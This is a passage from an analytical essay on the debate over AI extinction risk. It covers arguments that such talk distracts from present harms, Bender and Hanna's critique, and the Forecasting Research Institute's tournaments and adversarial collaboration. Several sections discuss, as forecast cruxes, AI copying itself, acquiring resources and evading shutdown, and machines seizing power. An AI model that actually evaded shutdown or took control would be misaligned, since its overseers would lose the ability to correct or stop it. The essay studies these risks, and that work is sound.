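| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Self-improvement could bring very rapid gains | Bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data could prevent one |

The other three points are about policy. Both sides want companies to be open about safety and submit to independent audits, and both want governments to employ people who understand AI. They also think AI's spread through the economy is generally good. The statement does not mention limits on who may obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits because restricting access would concentrate the technology in a few hands.

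Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast reliable. The two sides jointly expected that in early 2029 the world would look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after they made this forecast, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecast is already in doubt with more than two years to run, although one can reply that mathematics is not science and that people chose the problem. The result is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* forecasters had agreed to these predictions "only barely".

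### The charge of distraction

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked why people should not care about both. The editorial had already answered this by claiming that talk of doomsday makes it harder to work on present risks. David Thorstad, whose main arguments against the singularity are technical, has made the same complaint.

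Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from such sources. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
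- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Technology executives do dominate policy discussions, but powerful industries usually do, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

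They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported", but accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Readers can still check most of the evidence for themselves.

The verdict seems right about the causal claims, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it still receive funding. But to measure distraction, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Suppose funding rose from $100 million to $120 million while such talk spread, but would otherwise have risen to $150 million. The talk would then have cost the field $30 million.

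Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw public concern away from present harms by showing people different accounts of AI's dangers. According to DIZH, a research initiative in Zurich, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Hoes later used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when summarising the result on social media. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to the phrase but points out that it makes the finding more credible, since any bias Hoes had would have favoured the opposite result.

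This is good evidence that worrying about one risk does not stop a person from worrying about another. Institutions are different, because a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings must drop one on biased hiring software to add one on extinction, even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiment does not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes was also careful to tell the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

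Figures on research staff suggest that present harms have not lost out to future risks. The AI Futures Project notes that Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, and estimates that about 125 researchers across all companies were working on keeping advanced AI under control. The estimate of 125 is a rough projection from an old count, but the gap is large.

Talk of extinction may also be less effective than either side supposes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but did not test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If they are right, campaigners against extinction have a practical reason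 to talk about those harms too.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine a more ambitious argument for setting superintelligence aside. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation. Society already has good reasons to work on those failings, so there is little need to study machines that take over. But almost any accident with any technology involves a human failing somewhere, and someone would have to study takeovers to find out which failings could lead to one.

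### Bender and Hanna's refusal

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute DAIR, reject the debate's vocabulary. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for several different technologies. Programs that transcribe speech, rank job applicants or generate text have little in common, but the shared name makes them look like a single technology that is developing into a mind. They also argue that a language model produces likely sequences of words, and the reader supplies the meaning.

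Bender and Hanna see the people who promise salvation through AI and the people who fear extinction as fundamentally alike. Both groups describe the technology as immensely powerful and its arrival as inevitable, which Bender and Hanna think helps companies sell it. In their view, estimating the chance of superintelligence would mean accepting that description. They recommend ridicule, as Carrico does, and would rather ask what task a company is automating, how anyone has tested the product, who gains from it and who gets hurt.

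Their questions are useful to anyone whose employer has just bought an AI product. A hospital that had asked what data a diagnostic tool used and how it performed elsewhere might have avoided Epic's sepsis predictor. The claim about two sides of a coin is less fair to people like Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop companies from building the AI he fears, and so does not think its arrival is inevitable.

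### When a new question answers the old one

A critic who replaces the proponent's question answers it only if the new account implies something about the old question. Suppose a buyer asks a neighbour whether a house is likely to flood. The neighbour can answer without mentioning water by saying that the house stands on top of a hill. Saying that the roof leaks would give the buyer useful information but wouldn't answer the question.

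Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction may be right that it does harm, since it could crowd out every other concern about AI. But the danger of extinction could still be real, and whether the harm is justified depends partly on that danger. The same is true of Carrico's complaint about attention to the future.

Most of Farrell and Shalizi's essay implies nothing about superintelligence either, but two of their claims do. They argue that no plausible AI descended from present technology can replace bureaucracy, because officials have to weigh goals that can't be measured on a common scale. In the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to balance the needs of the army against those of civilians, and no calculation could find the best balance. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will abolish politics. But the officials made their decisions without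 a formula, and a machine could do the same. A machine that had seized power would also have only its own goals to balance.

Farrell and Shalizi also say that statistical models sacrifice performance in rare cases and with "anything genuinely novel" to perform well on average. AI's recent mathematical proofs show that this limit is not strict. If it were, AI could contribute little to the discoveries that an intelligence explosion requires. However, a machine can try thousands of proofs and let a computer reject the bad ones, whereas a welfare office cannot try thousands of decisions on a family in unusual circumstances. The claim may therefore still hold for work that nobody can check easily, which may include a good deal of AI research. Developed in this way, it would be a technical objection to a fast takeoff.

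Bender and Hanna's questions about who profits from AI have no bearing on what future machines will be able to do. Their account of language models is relevant if they mean that a system that only predicts words can never do original intellectual work. That claim is no longer tenable, because a computer-checked proof is valid whether or not the program that found it understood anything. If they mean only that the program lacks understanding, they may be right, but like Searle's argument, that puts no limit on what the program can do.

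Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful technologies take decades to change a society. If that is always true, a singularity that transforms the world within months will not happen, whatever the machines can do. Their argument is much weaker against the narrower claim that a company could build a superintelligence before the rest of the economy catches up. They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, but in a footnote to their guide on AI as Normal Technology they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. To rule that out, they would have to show that a company would soon run out of things it could learn from internal research alone.

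## What happened when the two sides examined each other's case

The *AI 2027* forecasters and their critics spent two days together before they wrote down what they agreed on. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has had people who disagree about AI debate for months, and recorded their probability estimates at the start and end. These exchanges gave little support to proponents' frequent claim that sceptics would come round if they studied the case properly. They also gave little support to others' suspicion that people worried about AI would calm down if they spent less time with each other and met thoughtful opponents.

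### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats to humanity. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions that everyone could accept.

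Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then revised them in teams. The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for reasons that helped other people forecast better. But nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster, so for distant questions it rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

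| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to be less worried. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at this task put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. However, that group contained only five people, and the payment method favoured people who knew the other participants. Superforecasters beat experts at predicting answers only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought.

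The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two groups closer to agreement. Morris, also writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that they disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

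Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could check the answer for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This is weak support, because anyone who expects the danger to come from machines that don't exist yet would forecast the same way. They also found that the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is better evidence, since it is a mistake about the present, but it does not explain why the superforecasters did not change their minds.

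Participants gave more ordinary explanations. One said that replies on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another had wanted calls because comment threads seemed too clumsy for such complicated subjects. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect who volunteered, as it does among people who choose to study the arguments.

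A survey after the tournament asked both groups to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so doubts about whether the technology would arrive explain only a little of the gap. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' was little more than twice as high. Only 23 experts answered, but a separate study found a similar pattern the next year.

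Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the main threats to humanity.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. Scott Alexander wrote in July 2023 that he suspected many participants had never properly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, would not be enough to absorb it. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive project that April and May, partly to test such objections, and published the results in March 2024.

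*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists worried about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

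The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and other material on the danger. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise what the other believed. Moderators stepped in when written discussions became combative. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

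At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or any collapse lasting at least a million years.

Even that small change had little to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of study, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had corrected a typing error.

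The groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in their summary, but "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that misunderstanding did not cause the dispute. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

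The result is strong evidence against the claim that any intelligent sceptic who spends enough time on the question will come to share the worry. It is much weaker evidence about newcomers, because the institute chose sceptics who had already kept a very low estimate through four months of discussion, and people who were easier to persuade would not have qualified. The project also tested the worried group less severely, because the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with specialists on AI risk.

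### Measuring what would change a mind

The participants' main job was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. The participants and staff came up with about 250. The institute then collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

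A crux is useful only if it could go either way and the answer would make a difference. To combine these two requirements, Rosenberg and colleagues use a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event, the value of learning the answer is the uncertainty a person expects to lose:

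V = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

Dividing V by H(P(U)) compares the crux with an infallible oracle who reveals whether a catastrophe will happen. In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The crux is whether AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030, which she thinks is 35% likely. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. By this formula, learning the answer would give Alice about 2% of the information she could get from the oracle. That score put the crux among the better questions for the worried group.

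Sceptics' low estimates limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who gives a probability of 0.1% can't consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already makes up the whole 0.1%. A sceptic who expects to stay sceptical is therefore not necessarily being stubborn.

Many popular topics were almost worthless as cruxes. The median person in each group said their view would not change if American economic growth exceeded 4% a year, or if a law required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. The best question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. For the worried group, the best question with an answer by 2030 was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates, a result that would not change the median sceptic's view.

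Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people they trust changed their minds, good new evidence must have appeared. That is a sensible way to use testimony, but it doesn't identify the evidence. Somebody would have to ask the five researchers what would make them halve their estimates before such a crux could be useful to an opponent.

The crux that promised to bring the most pairs of opponents closer was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The institute illustrates its effect with a pair it calls Blake and Yael:

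| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly will. Their views will move closer only if the testers find nothing alarming. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. Blake's estimate would move unusually little for a sceptic. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after such a discovery, but the sceptics gave it only a 1% chance.

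These figures are rough because people are poor judges of what will change their minds. The worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them cited official interest in AI as their reason for lowering theirs. Another crux was whether AI would cause two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said two such disasters would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 37%. When the institute asked again and recommended an hour's thought, the answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

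### What the disagreement was about

Both the sceptics and the worried group expected powerful AI. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

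Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing:

| When AI causes such a disaster | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows do not add up because each figure is a separate median.) The sceptics expected nearly as much trouble in total, spread over a much longer time. In Nielsen's terms, both groups thought human-level machines were highly probable but disagreed about whether those machines would quickly become much more capable. The sceptics expected that many important jobs would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

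Some of the 405-year difference may come from the wording of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether AI would count as the main force if people followed the advice of machines that served them well, or gradually turned themselves into machines. Depending on how they answered, two participants who imagined the same future could have given very different dates.

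The institute asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried group put the probability at 43% and the sceptics at 2%. Agreement on this question would not have settled the argument about danger, because ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make one less likely. Each view had supporters in both groups. Some reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if its AI were under control, others that AI capable of producing such growth would be dangerous.

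Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different habits of reasoning. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly. The worried participants gave theory more weight and pointed to the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. One of them, under the name Teshi, noticed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and so conclude that extinction is unlikely. Worried people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and conclude that survival is unlikely.

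The institute does not know why people prefer one method to the other, and mentions training, personality and social pressure as possible reasons. People can use each method to check the other. If the steps to extinction multiply to 1% and the steps to survival multiply to 20%, the two results total 21% when they should total 100%, so at least one list must contain steps that are unnecessary or less uncertain than they look. Each participant could do this check alone, and would have to correct a list before arguing with anyone else.

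### The scores so far

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On the whole, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. Both had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

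| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more on the speed of AI. The evidence is much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give, because these results mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

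The experts' advantage did not extend to other technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect rapid progress in it, which would have made the experts look accurate on AI but not on carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending current trends.

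The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Morris had already explained one reason why short-run results might not show which group is right about 2100. The two groups made similar forecasts on many short-run questions, and an outcome both sides expected doesn't favor either one.

Benchmarks also measure only how capable AI is. Whether it kills everyone depends too on what it tries to do, whether people can stop it and how governments respond. Superforecasters who assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070 still put extinction by 2100 at 1%, half of what experts in the same survey had said without that assumption. They could therefore admit they were wrong about the speed of progress without adopting the experts' view of the danger. Faster progress should matter more to sceptics whose main reason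 was lack of time. One participant in the 2023 project said his view would be substantially different for the twenty-second century or later, because everything that had to go wrong would take so long. His argument is weaker if AI arrives decades earlier than he expected.

Most of the 2023 cruxes and another group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One of the tournament questions is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

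### Events and changes of mind in 2026

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

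Participants in the 2023 project had considered a similar event. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group gave it 10%. Neither group expected this to change the risk of catastrophe much. The worried group's median for a catastrophe was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. These forecasts are compatible with Patel's reaction, because he changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive, while the participants were estimating whether AI would destroy humanity.

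Patel's conclusion also depends on an argument for extending the case from mathematics to AI research, where results are often much harder to check than proofs. A critic can accept every new theorem and still dispute this step, which concerns something AI companies can measure.

Ege Erdil, one of the three founders of Mechanize who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave a longer forecast in a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In 2008 Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. The two were answering different questions, but a forecast of 2040 now counts as cautious. Events have shifted the range of respectable opinion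 a long way, though people within that range still disagree.

Arguments are probably more persuasive to people who have not yet made up their minds. Essays on AI risk changed the views of Scott Alexander's readers, and much of the effect lasted a month, whereas 80 hours of reading and discussion barely changed the views of the institute's sceptics. With people who are already committed, an event has an advantage over an argument if they said beforehand that the event was unlikely. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance can't easily claim to have expected it.

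A bet makes such a commitment harder to forget. In the comments on the tournament's results, two readers discussed a survey in which members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. One reader attributed the difference to the use of odds, while the other attributed it to the very unlikely events the survey had given as examples and proposed a small bet on a follow-up study. They then discussed an experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations, and both said they would like to see it.

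The METR question would suit a larger bet between the two sides. Suppose a worried participant stakes $10 that testers will find the dangerous abilities by 2030, and a sceptic stakes $90 that they won't. The worried participant would expect to gain $15, using that group's median forecast of 25%, and the sceptic would expect to gain $9, using the sceptics' 1%. Both should therefore be happy to bet. The bet would be settled in 2030, but the institute estimates that a pair like Blake and Yael would still have about 95% of their disagreement about catastrophe.
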